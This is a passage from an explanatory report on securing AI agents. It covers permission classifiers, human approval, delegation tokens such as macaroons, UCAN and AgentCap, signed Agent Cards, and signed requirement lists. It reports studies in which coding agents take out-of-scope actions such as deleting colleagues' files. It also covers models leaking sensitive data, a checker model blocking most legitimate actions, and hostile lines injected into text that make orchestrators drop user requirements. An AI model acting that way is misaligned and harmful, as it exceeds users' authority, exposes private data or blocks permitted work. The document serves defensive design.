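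But rules can be wrong even when they are applied deterministically, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into rules, and one draft blocked every tool, including the login tools, until the customer had logged in. Automatic checks found structural faults of this sort in 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. A rule from an earlier trial was well formed but refused 96% of the calls it covered in runs where the agent had done its task properly.

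Having a model write new rules for each request avoids some of the work, but the rules can't enforce details that the request leaves out. Attacks on Progent, a system that works this way, still succeeded 5.6% of the time in Yu and colleagues' banking test. Most of the successes came from requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name the payee and so give the rule no account number to enforce.

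The case for judgement is strongest where nobody can list the permitted actions beforehand. A coding assistant may need thousands of different commands, most of them harmless in one place and destructive in another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI classifier that reviews such commands in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read, since either could mislead it. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

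In November 2026, Yang, Zhou et al. looked more closely at that kind of mistake in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code jobs such as deleting old files, some of which belonged to colleagues. Each product's AI checker reviewed its own agent's actions.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Approved when the request stated the scope |
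|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% |

Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage of review, which Claude Code treats as a block. Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23.

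The checkers mostly lacked information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A request to delete old files doesn't specify whose files, and even a cleverer model can at best ask about a limit that nobody has stated. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence giving the scope, the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents themselves had that sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These conditions were favourable, because the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key and nobody was attacking the agents.

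This result favours starting with Silverlock's approach, since a stated scope improved both the agents and their checkers. Judgement is still necessary, because the misled ledger agent used a permitted operation for a harmful purpose, which a capable reviewer might have noticed.

In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), an action goes ahead only if the agent has the capability, the task's ceiling permits it, the budget covers it, and a fixed policy or a person approves it. Approval can't make up for a missing capability. If an AI reviewer's approval is treated the same way, the reviewer can block actions the other checks permit but can't override their refusals, and its mistakes can do no more harm than the ceiling allows.

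Silverlock and Google disagree less than their slogans suggest, since Silverlock says that the two models fit together and Beyond Zero has fixed rules of its own. The remaining question is where to put effort, which depends on the task. The ledger agent does the same five things every night, so fixed rules can decide nearly every action. A coding assistant needs a much higher ceiling on its permissions, which leaves more decisions to the reviewer.

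### When to ask a person

Many products deal with uncertainty by asking the user to approve each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this approach. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

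Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. These facts less easily explain why refusals fell as requests mounted up. The 89% is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that the same product approved over half of out-of-scope actions. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous to any reviewer, but a command that deletes a colleague's old file looks just like one that deletes the user's own.

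People review an agent's requests better when asked about something they can judge. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run individual commands, but 39% of the plans it presents. A plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, which the user knows something about. But most approval requests in working products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

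A better request can help, but it has a drawback. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers review a simulated agent's actions. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor an innocently named file that it had built earlier from the raw invoices.

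| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full history | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance, but the overall trend is clear. Even the best version let through a quarter of the unsafe actions, and it took twice as long as the shortest version. A company can give each request half a minute of attention when there are a few a day, but not when there are hundreds.

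Letting users write their own rules did not solve the problem in Yan's study, in which 113 people without software backgrounds spent about 11 minutes supervising an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Those who could set rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140. They then approved two-thirds of the requests that went beyond the assigned task, and ended up blocking 40% of such actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed every action. Of the 148 unauthorised actions that ran in the rule-writing group, 133 had a person's approval. (Yan assigned some later recruits to that group without randomising, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

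Silverlock would reserve human approval for creating or changing a task template, which affects every later run, and for releasing a high-risk action that the ceiling already includes. Approval for a high-risk action should name a particular resource and expire. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves, even with its classifier running. Human approval could suit the shop's refunds if the manager sees the order and the customer's complaint, not just the support agent's summary.

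It can be hard to tell when human approval has stopped working as a safeguard. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so careful reviewers would also approve nearly all of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than greater trust in the agent. Better warning signs are approvals given faster than anyone could read the request and a refusal rate that falls over the day.

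Another sign is that people avoid permission requests. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to allow some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them and uninformative requests in 31.

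The most direct check is to copy Anthropic's experiment. The shop could occasionally put a refund with no matching complaint into the manager's queue, with the payment disabled. If the manager approves most of these, the shop should send the manager fewer refunds, perhaps only those above $50, and let fixed rules decide the rest.

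## Passing authority from one agent to another

Suppose the manager reads a complaint and approves a $60 refund. The manager tells the support agent, the support agent asks the payments agent, and the payments agent calls the payment company. The payment company sees only a request from the shop's payments agent. For the approval to count at the end of this chain, the agents have to accurately pass along who asked, what they asked for, and within what limits.

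The details of an authorization are easy to lose when one agent passes a task to another. A support agent authorized to refund $60 on order 81 may tell the next agent only to "refund this customer". An agent's name is also a poor substitute for the name of the person who gave the instruction. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* points out that some agents exist for only seconds, and argues that responsibility has to trace back to whoever assigned the task.

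Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, describe a longer chain. A traveller in Los Angeles gives a coordinating agent, Atlas, $5,000 to arrange a trip to Paris for two. Atlas assigns the flights to an agent called Skyway, with a budget of $1,500, and assigns hotels, restaurants and local transport to three other agents. When Skyway contacts an airline, the airline needs evidence that a traveller authorised the booking and that the fare is within $1,500. It doesn't need to know about the hotel or the reason for the trip, and Subramanian and Sengupta prefer to withhold both to protect the traveller's privacy.

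### Three ways to pass authority on

The simplest method is for Atlas to share its credential with Skyway. Skyway can then spend the whole $5,000 on anything Atlas may buy, and the airline can't tell the two agents apart.

A second method is to record the chain inside the token. Skyway uses token exchange to obtain a new token, which has the traveller as its subject and an "actor" claim that names Skyway. Another actor claim, nested inside that one, names Atlas as the earlier actor. As Silverlock notes, this lets investigators attribute an action to everyone in the chain.

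Token exchange can record the original delegation chain in nested claims, though a server may leave them out. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different protocol, therefore goes too far in objecting that token exchange leaves no record of the chain. It also makes two better objections. Only the authorisation server can narrow a token, so Skyway has to go back to that server each time it delegates part of its task. A server at another company can't verify the token unless the two companies have arranged this beforehand.

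Nested claims also list the agents but not the limits each one received. The airline can see that Atlas passed the task to Skyway, but not that Atlas had a spending limit of $5,000 and gave Skyway a limit of $1,500. It has to trust that the authorisation server checked Skyway's limit against Atlas's.

In the third method, Atlas makes a narrower token from its own and gives it to Skyway. The airline can then check for itself that the new token is narrower.

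### Macaroons, Biscuit and UCAN

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) showed how the holder of a token can restrict the authority it grants without contacting the service that issued it. The method uses HMAC, a function that combines a key with a message to produce a short fingerprint. Anyone with the key can compute the fingerprint, but nobody can recover the key from it.

One of their examples is a storage service that keeps data in numbered chunks:

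1. The service computes the fingerprint of a random identifier, using a secret key that only it knows. The identifier and fingerprint form a macaroon, which gives access to every chunk.
2. The holder wants to share only chunks 100 to 500. The holder adds this restriction, known as a caveat, and computes its fingerprint using the previous fingerprint as the key. The holder passes on the new fingerprint and keeps the old one back.
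3. The next holder adds a "read only" caveat in the same way.
4. When someone presents the macaroon, the service repeats the calculation from its secret key. If the final fingerprint matches, nobody has altered the caveats, and the service checks that the request satisfies all of them.

With *K* as the secret key, the three fingerprints are:

f₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

f₁ = HMAC(f₀, "chunks 100 to 500")

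f₂ = HMAC(f₁, "read only")

The last holder has f₂ but not f₁, so it cannot produce a valid macaroon that lacks the "read only" caveat. Holders can add caveats but not remove them. This is called attenuation, the rule that each grant may only narrow the one before it.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, such as confirmation that a user belongs to a certain group. For refunds, the shop could require proof from the system where managers record approvals.

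Macaroons have two drawbacks for chains of agents. Only a service with the secret key can verify one, so a payment company could not check a macaroon that the shop had issued. The caveats also record the limits but not who added them, which is the opposite of the problem with nested actor claims.

Biscuit deals with the first drawback by reproducing the macaroon design with public-key signatures, so anyone with the right public keys can verify a token (Clever Cloud, *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems*, 2021). Clever Cloud found macaroon caveats awkward because each developer had to invent a way to write and test them. Biscuit therefore includes a small logic language that can express roles and hierarchies as well as simple limits. According to Biscuit's documentation, a holder can add a block of restrictions offline, and changing or removing a block makes the signature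 invalid. The project now belongs to the Eclipse Foundation, which lists a major release in June 2025.

UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network), specified by Zelenka, Holmgren and colleagues, starts the chain of delegation with the user instead of a server. Each grant is a certificate signed by one party and issued to the next, so a verifier can see who granted authority to whom, and with what limits.

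| Method | What the service learns about the chain | Who can narrow the grant | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credential | Only the original holder | Nobody along the chain | Any service that accepts the credential |
| Nested actor claims | The person and the agents | The authorisation server | Services that trust that server |
| Macaroon | The limits | Any holder | The issuing service |
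| Biscuit | The limits | Any holder | Anyone with the public keys |
| UCAN | The parties and the limits | Any holder allowed to delegate | Anyone with the public keys |

A careless grant can still give away a great deal of authority. UCAN's delegation specification includes a pattern called Powerline, in which one party automatically passes all its future grants to another. This is useful for a person with several devices, but the specification tells developers to use it with care. An AI agent that received such a grant would have standing authority over anything its owner was later given access to.

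*AIP* reports that Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation*, also from 2026, builds its proposed delegation tokens directly on macaroons, one of the older designs.

### A chain with three hops

AgentCap, the gate that Suresh and Gao built for MCP tools, has an exact rule for attenuation. Let a token permit action *a* on resource *r*, with a budget of *b* calls, an expiry time *e* and a remaining depth *d*, which is how many more times agents may pass the authority on. A child token, marked with a prime, is valid only if:

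a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

When one agent passes authority to another, the action and resource must stay the same. The budget and lifetime may stay the same or shrink. The depth must shrink, so every chain of delegation eventually ends.

Suppose the policy engine lets Atlas place holds on airline seats. Skyway passes part of the work to a fare agent, which brings in a seat agent:

| Grant | Action and resource | Calls | Expires | Remaining depth | Valid? |
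|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine to Atlas | Hold airline seats | 10 | 10:30 | 3 | Yes |
| Atlas to Skyway | Hold airline seats | 6 | 10:20 | 2 | Yes |
| Skyway to fare agent | Hold airline seats | 3 | 10:10 | 1 | Yes |
| Fare agent to seat agent, first attempt | Hold airline seats | 5 | 10:10 | 0 | No |
| Fare agent to seat agent, second attempt | Hold airline seats | 2 | 10:10 | 0 | Yes |

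The first attempt fails because the fare agent has three calls and tries to give away five. Atlas's ten calls make no difference. On the second attempt, the seat agent receives two calls but can't pass them on because no depth is left.

When the seat agent uses its token, the gateway in front of the airline tool works from the newest grant (the leaf) back to the original one (the root):

1. It checks the fare agent's signature on the leaf, confirms that nobody has revoked the grant, and compares its limits with those of the fare agent's own grant. Two calls is no more than three, the expiry is no later, and depth 0 is less than 1.
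2. It does the same for the grant that Skyway signed, comparing three calls with six.
3. It does the same for the grant that Atlas signed, comparing six calls with ten.
4. It checks the policy engine's signature on the root token.

The request fails if any step fails. If Atlas has withdrawn Skyway's grant, the seat agent's token stops working, even though nobody has changed or revoked the token itself. The gateway checks the whole chain again for each request instead of relying on an earlier result.

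In Suresh and Gao's tests, the system rejected all nine of the designers' attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. This shows that the code follows the rule, but it gives little evidence of how the system would handle attacks the designers didn't think of.

The rule compares each child with its parent but not with its siblings, so it doesn't limit their combined spending. If Atlas's token covered spending, Atlas could let each of its four agents spend the full $5,000. Every grant would obey the rule, but together the agents could spend $20,000. To prevent this, some system has to keep a running total for the whole trip, which a signed token can't do by itself.

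### When an agent has to ask for more

An agent sometimes discovers halfway through a task that it needs authority nobody has given it. A2A 1.0, released in March 2026, has a procedure for this. AGNTCY gives the example of an engineer who asks a coordinating agent to find out why an online checkout has slowed down, and to fix it if that is safe. The coordinator brings in a specialist agent, which decides to restart the payments service. A rule requires approval for restarts, so the request travels upwards:

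1. The specialist moves its task into a state called TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED and attaches a message explaining what it wants to do.
2. The coordinator can't approve a restart either, so it moves its own task for the engineer into the same state.
3. The engineer sees a request to restart one named service, as part of the job they originally assigned.

This makes the request fairly easy for the engineer to judge. But A2A standardises only the request. The current working draft does not define the scope, format, lifetime or revocation of whatever the engineer sends back, so one company's software might treat "yes" as permission for a single restart, while another's might treat it as permission to restart anything until the task ends.

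Under the draft, entering the paused state does not itself authorise anything, and agents must not assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) adds that the credential should reach the specialist by a separate channel, because every agent along the chain could read a credential sent back through the chain.

An A2A request has no field that names the operation it invokes. The coordinator writes "restart the payments service" in ordinary text, and the specialist must interpret it. Agent Cards list skills, but a request does not identify one. A gate between the two agents therefore has no operation name to check against its rules. It can apply them only later, when the specialist calls a tool through MCP and the tool's name appears in the request.

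AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the coordinator declares the skill, actions and resources it expects the work to involve. The specialist could refuse a request that went beyond the declaration. The declaration must only reduce what the coordinator may do, since otherwise an agent could gain authority by declaring it. Nobody has registered such an extension yet, and AGNTCY's service does not issue the task-bound permission that the engineer's approval should produce.

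### Three designs for delegation

Researchers have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to existing login systems. Its design uses one token to identify the user, a second to describe the agent, and a third, which the user signs, to authorise the agent to act. The third token refers to the other two, so a service can confirm that this user authorised this agent.

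South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a particular folder. They recommend starting with resources, because software can list them and enforce the limits reliably. A user might write that the agent may use the folders for one project but not the financial ones. A language model would turn this into formal rules, which the user would check before they took effect.

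This works well when a person passes authority to an agent but less well when one agent instructs another, an objection Ibrahim and Li (2026) raise in *Overlaying Governance*. Their June design replaces fixed permissions in tokens with a graph of relationships, which the system checks on every request. An agent may open a file only if a chain of delegations leads to the agent from a user who may open the file, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to.

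In their example, Bob has permission to view an engineering folder and delegates that permission to an agent for one hour. The agent can open the folder while it has a session in the engineering department's area. Once the hour ends or an administrator removes the session, the agent's next access check fails. The check also fails if Bob loses access, because the agent's delegation chain no longer starts with someone who can view the folder. With signed tokens, somebody would have to find and revoke the agent's copy.

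The graph needs a central system that all the agents can reach and trust, so it suits a single company best. Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, addresses agents from different companies. The May proposal is for a signed credential that names the agent, the issuer, the permitted actions and the conditions on them. There are four basic types of condition, each with its own test for narrowing. An insurance agent that negotiates claims might pass on its authority like this:

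| Type of condition | The agent's own limit | A valid narrower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Settle for up to $5,000 | Settle for up to $3,000 |
| Time window | Weekdays in April | Weekdays in the first half of April |
| List | Collision and property damage claims | Collision claims |
| Text pattern | Records whose names begin "claims/auto/" | One record in that group |

A request must meet every condition in the credential, and the receiving company refuses it if information is missing or a condition is of an unknown type. The company may add stricter rules but may not relax the credential's. Enforcing a running total, such as $50,000 a week across many orders, requires shared records, and Madhira leaves such enforcement to optional additions. The proposal rests on two hypothetical cases, in insurance and aerospace supply, so its practicality is still uncertain.

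The designs also differ on whether a service should have to contact anyone before accepting a request. The IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile*, an Internet-Draft from September 2026, describes a rental service that wants to confirm a customer's authority without contacting any of the parties involved. But Subramanian and Sengupta point out that revoking a token is extremely hard, or even impossible, if services check it entirely offline, and they would accept the delay of an online check in most cases. That seems right for payments, where a few extra milliseconds matter little and accepting a revoked grant could lose a lot of money. For reading a low-risk document, an offline check of a token that expires within minutes is probably enough.

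### What counts as narrower

All of these designs depend on checking that one grant is narrower than another. Amounts and dates can be compared with simple arithmetic, but actions are often harder to compare.

Suppose the shop lets a marketplace seller's agent "refund up to $200", but the seller's system has no permission specifically for refunds. The closest is "adjust order", which also covers price changes and replacement goods. Limiting adjustments to $100 would still allow those other changes, which the shop never agreed to. The two companies may also define "refund" differently, as one might include store credit or postage when the other doesn't.

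Inside one company, an administrator can write a list of which permissions include which. Two companies have separate lists, and nobody is in charge of both. Ibrahim and Li accept that the ordering of scopes depends on the domain, as do Subramanian and Sengupta in a footnote. Madhira observes that two services can both follow OAuth correctly and still interpret the same permission differently.

AgentCap avoids the problem by requiring the action and resource to be identical at every hop. This is safe but inflexible. An agent that is allowed to read all orders can't give a helper permission to read only order 81. That counts as a different resource, so the helper needs a new token from the policy engine. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run organisations to future work.

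Madhira proposes a shared vocabulary with agreed definitions, and refusal whenever a term is unclear. Industries with established categories, such as insurance, might manage this. Elsewhere, companies will probably do best to delegate to one another only what both sides can count or list, such as amounts in a named currency, dates and particular payees. Anything vaguer can go back to a person.

### An agent that serves several people

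A delegation chain normally begins with one person, but an agent in a shared workspace may answer to several people with different rights. In Silverlock's example, Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not.

An agent that serves several users can leak one user's data to another even when the record of delegation is perfect. The delegation chain can prove that Alice authorised the agent to fetch her data. Once that data is in the model's context, however, it is text like any other, and nothing in the chain stops the agent from using it to answer Bob's question. Similarly, if the agent saves a summary it wrote for Alice and reuses it for Bob, he receives her data without the agent fetching anything.

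*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes this as a decision problem with several principals with different goals, roles and access to information. Silverlock reports that the study found more privacy violations as conversations went on. *Harness-MU* (2026) proposes a harness that gives each user a fixed profile, including their rank in the organisation, and has the agent write a separate reply to each user. Rank may settle whose instructions come first, but it does not settle who may see which information. For example, a junior personnel clerk may be allowed to read salaries that a senior engineer is not allowed to see.

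One could hope that the model will simply use discretion. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, tested how well models do this in 125 simulated office tasks. In each one, an agent collected information for its user and sent it to someone else, such as a manager, a colleague or an outside client. It normally had access to four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not see. These are the results for four of the nine models:

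| Model | Cases with at least one sensitive item disclosed | Share of sensitive items disclosed | Share of needed items included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53% |

Grok-3 had the highest rate of disclosure and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest. DeepSeek-R1's result is less impressive because it also left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced the share of cases with a disclosure from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also reduced the share of needed items included from 93% to 81%. GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled when users listed relevant sources without first removing the sensitive ones.

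These figures are only indirect evidence about shared agents. Each agent in the study worked for one user, who was entitled to all the information, and every case contained something to leak, which most office messages don't. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may leak less, though larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones. On the other hand, the recipients in the study could not question the agent, while Bob can keep rephrasing his question until he gets an answer.

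Silverlock suggests labeling every retrieved item and stored answer with whose authority the agent used to obtain it. Software outside the model would check the labels against the rights of the person asking, once before an item enters the model's context and again before the answer goes out. The second check is harder because a model can blend a restricted figure into a new sentence that carries no label. Until someone solves that problem, it is safer to keep a separate context for each person, containing only what that person may see. Bob's copy of the agent then can't reveal Alice's figures, but it also can't follow the parts of the team's discussion that depend on them.

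## Checking messages between agents

A delegation token can show that the support agent may request refunds. It gives the payments agent no reason to believe what a particular request contains, such as the statement that a manager approved $120 on order 81. Before paying, the payments agent or the software around it needs answers to four questions:

1. Who sent this message? (origin)
2. Did anyone alter it on the way? (integrity)
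3. Is what it states true? (truth)
4. Does it authorise the payment? (authority)

A message can pass one of these checks and fail another. If the support agent misread an approval for order 18 as one for order 81, its message about order 81 is genuine and unaltered but false. If the manager approved only $60, the agent can truthfully report that a manager approved a refund, but the approval doesn't cover $120. If a manager approves a refund because of a false complaint about a missing parcel, the payment is still properly authorized.

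Each of the available techniques answers only some of the questions:

| Technique | Origin | Integrity | Truth | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The machine at the other end of the connection | On that connection | No | No |
| Signed Agent Card | Whoever published the card | Of the card only | No | No |
| Signed list of the user's requirements | Whoever signed the list | Of the list | No | No, but software can enforce the listed limits |
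| Approval with enough valid signatures | The signers | Of the approval | No | Yes |
| Message with evidence from an independent log | The sending agent | Of the whole message | That a recorded event happened | Yes, if it includes an approval for this request |

### Signed Agent Cards

An agent reads another agent's Agent Card before contacting it. According to the documentation of AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, someone who altered a card or substituted a false one could redirect requests to another server, remove a login requirement or advertise skills the real agent doesn't have.

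A2A introduced signatures for cards in July 2025, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and check them. The procedure, which Ghumare describes, goes like this:

1. The publisher puts the card into canonical form, a single agreed way of writing the same data.
2. The publisher signs the canonical text with a private key. The signature goes into the card with a short header that gives the signing method, an ID for the key and a web address where the matching public key is available.
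3. A client that receives the card puts it into canonical form again, looks up the public key by its ID and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the address for requests, the check fails.
4. The client decides whether it trusts the organisation that owns the key.

The canonical form is necessary because a signature covers exact characters. One program may write an agent's name before its version number, and another may write the version number first. According to Docs.rs' *car-a2a 0.6.0*, the documentation for a library that signs cards, such differences between programming languages would otherwise make a genuine card fail the check.

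The fourth step is easy to forget. An impostor can sign a false card with its own key and publish that key at its own address, and the signature will be valid. The client therefore needs a list of keys or domains it already trusts, obtained from somewhere other than the card.

Signing is still worthwhile because TLS protects a card only in transit, while a signature stays with the card when someone stores it or passes it through a directory. Signing and checking are both optional in AG2, so developers have to turn them on. Ghumare recommends starting with checking, because an unverified card contains a URL that a stranger chose.

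A valid signature doesn't make the description on the card accurate or safe to read. The publisher can exaggerate, and Qiao and colleagues found that models nearly always chose the agent with the more positive description. The publisher can also plant instructions in the description, which may reach the client's model with the rest of the card.

*INTERSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that tool suppliers vouch for agents' skills, instead of agents vouching for their own. The supplier of a tool would sign a credential stating that a particular agent may use it, and other agents would check this credential before dealing with that agent. This would make it harder for agents to falsely advertise their skills, provided that suppliers are careful about what they sign. The paper sets out a design and reports no tests.

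### Messages have no signature of their own

A2A's signatures cover only the agent card. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed but Not Safe* that the specification defines no integrity fields for messages or for the results that agents return.

Mutual TLS protects a message only between one machine and the next. If the support agent's request goes through a coordinating agent, the coordinator can change $60 to $600, and the payments agent will receive the new figure over a secure connection from a machine it recognises.

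A 2026 Internet-Draft, an individual proposal to the IETF, would put each A2A message in a signed envelope that expires. The receiver could later prove what the sender had asserted, which existing protocols don't make possible.

Signing every message would guard against a coordinator that alters text it should only pass on. But many coordinators are supposed to read a request, divide up the work and write new instructions for each agent. A signature on the original message can't show whether the new instructions preserve its meaning.

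### Signed lists of requirements

An agent can leave out a limit, such as the manager's $60, when it writes instructions for another agent, even if nobody attacks the system. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested a way to preserve such limits.

In their system, an orchestrator reads the user's request and writes instructions for two workers. A fourth agent, the merger, combines their proposals into a final decision. The tasks were invented requests about computer access, financial approvals and new suppliers. Each request had three settings to choose and two mandatory requirements, along with preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule.

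A signed requirement list works as follows:

1. The orchestrator copies each requirement word for word from the request and writes a test that software can run. For "refunds and credits together must not exceed $500", the test would be refunds + credits ≤ 500.
2. The harness removes any item whose quotation does not appear in the request or whose test is not valid.
3. The harness puts the list into canonical form, ties it to this task and signs it with a key that no model can see.
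4. The software around each receiving agent checks the signature. If anyone has altered the list, the system stops.
5. The software runs every test on the merger's final decision. If one fails, the merger gets a single chance to correct the decision, and after that the system refuses to act.

The main comparison was with an ordinary structured list that had the same sort of content but no signature or tests. The model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each row of the table covers 48 tasks. An unsafe decision is one that the system carried out even though the decision broke at least one of the user's requirements.

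| Situation | Ordinary list, unsafe | Ordinary list, correct | Signed list, unsafe | Signed list, correct | Signed list, no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 56.2% | 43.8% | 14.6% | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| Requirement altered on the way | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| False tool result given to a worker | 64.6% | 35.4% | 14.6% | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| False tool result given to the merger | 52.1% | 47.9% | 12.5% | 43.8% | 43.8% |

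Across the three kinds of attack, unsafe decisions fell from 69.4% to 9.0%. Much of this improvement came from refusing to act. With no attacker, the signed list produced the same number of correct decisions as the ordinary one, and most of the unsafe decisions became refusals. This is worthwhile if a person can handle the refused cases, but an agent that stops on two tasks in five isn't much use on its own.

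The headline figure also combines the effects of testing and signing. When Chen and colleagues ran the same system with an unsigned list, it made unsafe decisions in an average of about 35% of runs across the three attacks, so the tests account for roughly the first half of the drop and the signature for the rest. The signature helped only when someone altered the list. In that case, the system with the unsigned list made unsafe decisions in 79.2% of runs, because the software tested each decision against the forged requirement.

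Running the tests in software caught 48 of the 61 decisions that broke a requirement, while asking a language model to do the checking caught 36. The model also raised many more false alarms.

The benefits were narrower with two other open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, although signing still stopped every altered list. These models seldom broke requirements when nobody was attacking, so there was less for the tests to catch. Without an attack, the signed list did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 11.1% unsafe decisions against 2.8% for gpt-oss-20b and 16.7% against 8.3% for gemma-4-12b. The orchestrator had sometimes written down the wrong requirement, and the software then enforced it. With only 36 tasks per model, each difference amounts to three cases and could easily be chance.

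### When the text is wrong before anyone signs it

A signature protects whatever the orchestrator wrote, including its mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding one hostile line to the text the orchestrator read. The line withdrew a requirement, reworded it or told the orchestrator to omit it. The check on quotations helped little, because the hostile line was part of the request and the orchestrator could quote it accurately.

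| Model | Unsafe, no attacker | Unsafe, hostile line added | Unsafe, hostile line added, with extra checks | Harmless requests refused by the extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0% | 22.2% |

The first two result columns are for the signed list. Every unsafe decision under this attack came from a list that was already wrong when the harness signed it, and every signature was valid.

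The extra checks run before signing. The most useful one searches the request for sentences containing words such as "must" or "only" and blocks signing if no item on the list covers them. All 76 unsafe decisions that the checks blocked had failed this check.

The refusal rates overstate how many correct decisions were lost to the checks. Together, the checks refused 34 harmless requests across the three models. Without the checks, 16 of those requests would have ended in an unsafe decision and 13 in no decision, so only five correct decisions were lost.

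The 0% figure is less reliable because Chen and colleagues drew up the word lists for the checks partly from the wording of their own attacks, and did not test attacks that use different words. An attacker who avoids the listed words, or who changes a number while leaving the quoted sentence intact, could still get through. They describe their result as a best case. Their evidence also comes mostly from small models. They tested only one commercial model, a low-cost version of GPT-5.6, on 12 tasks, and the hostile line corrupted its list every time.

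A safer design would keep the hostile line away from the orchestrator. Chen and colleagues recommend extracting requirements only from text the user is known to have written, or having the user confirm the list before the harness signs it. For the shop, the refund limit should come from the manager's instruction, and no requirements should come from the customer's email. The manager could confirm a list of two or three items fairly quickly, although people who confirm many lists will probably start to skim them.

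### How many signers an attacker has to control

A signed requirement list preserves limits but doesn't show whether anyone had the right to approve the payment. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) separates three things that designers often mix up. Communication covers which agents can deliver messages to which others. Authorisation covers whose signatures permit an action. Execution covers which agents can call the tool and whether the tool checks for permission first.

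One example is a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. An agent may pass along a message about the approval without having the right to sign an approval. Another agent may be able to request the payment but not approve it. A gate at the payment tool therefore has to check the approval itself, whichever agent delivered it.

In this system, the gate accepts an approval if it meets three conditions. The approval must refer to this exact claim and action, be recent enough, and include signatures from a sufficient group of signers. If *S* is the set of people whose valid signatures appear and 𝒬 is the list of sufficient groups, the last condition requires every member of some group *Q* in 𝒬 to be in *S*. Two signatures from the same person count once.

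The authority cut is the size of the smallest sufficient group:

κ = min |*Q*|, over all *Q* in 𝒬

If the shop's manager can approve a refund alone, the only sufficient group is {manager}, so κ = 1. An attacker who controls the manager's key can produce a valid approval for a false claim. Suppose instead that the shop requires any two of the manager, the accountant and the owner. The sufficient groups are now:

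{manager, accountant}, {manager, owner}, {accountant, owner}

Each has two members, so κ = 2, and one stolen key is no longer enough. Adding more agents between the signers and the payment tool does not change κ, because an agent that only passes messages along is not a signer.

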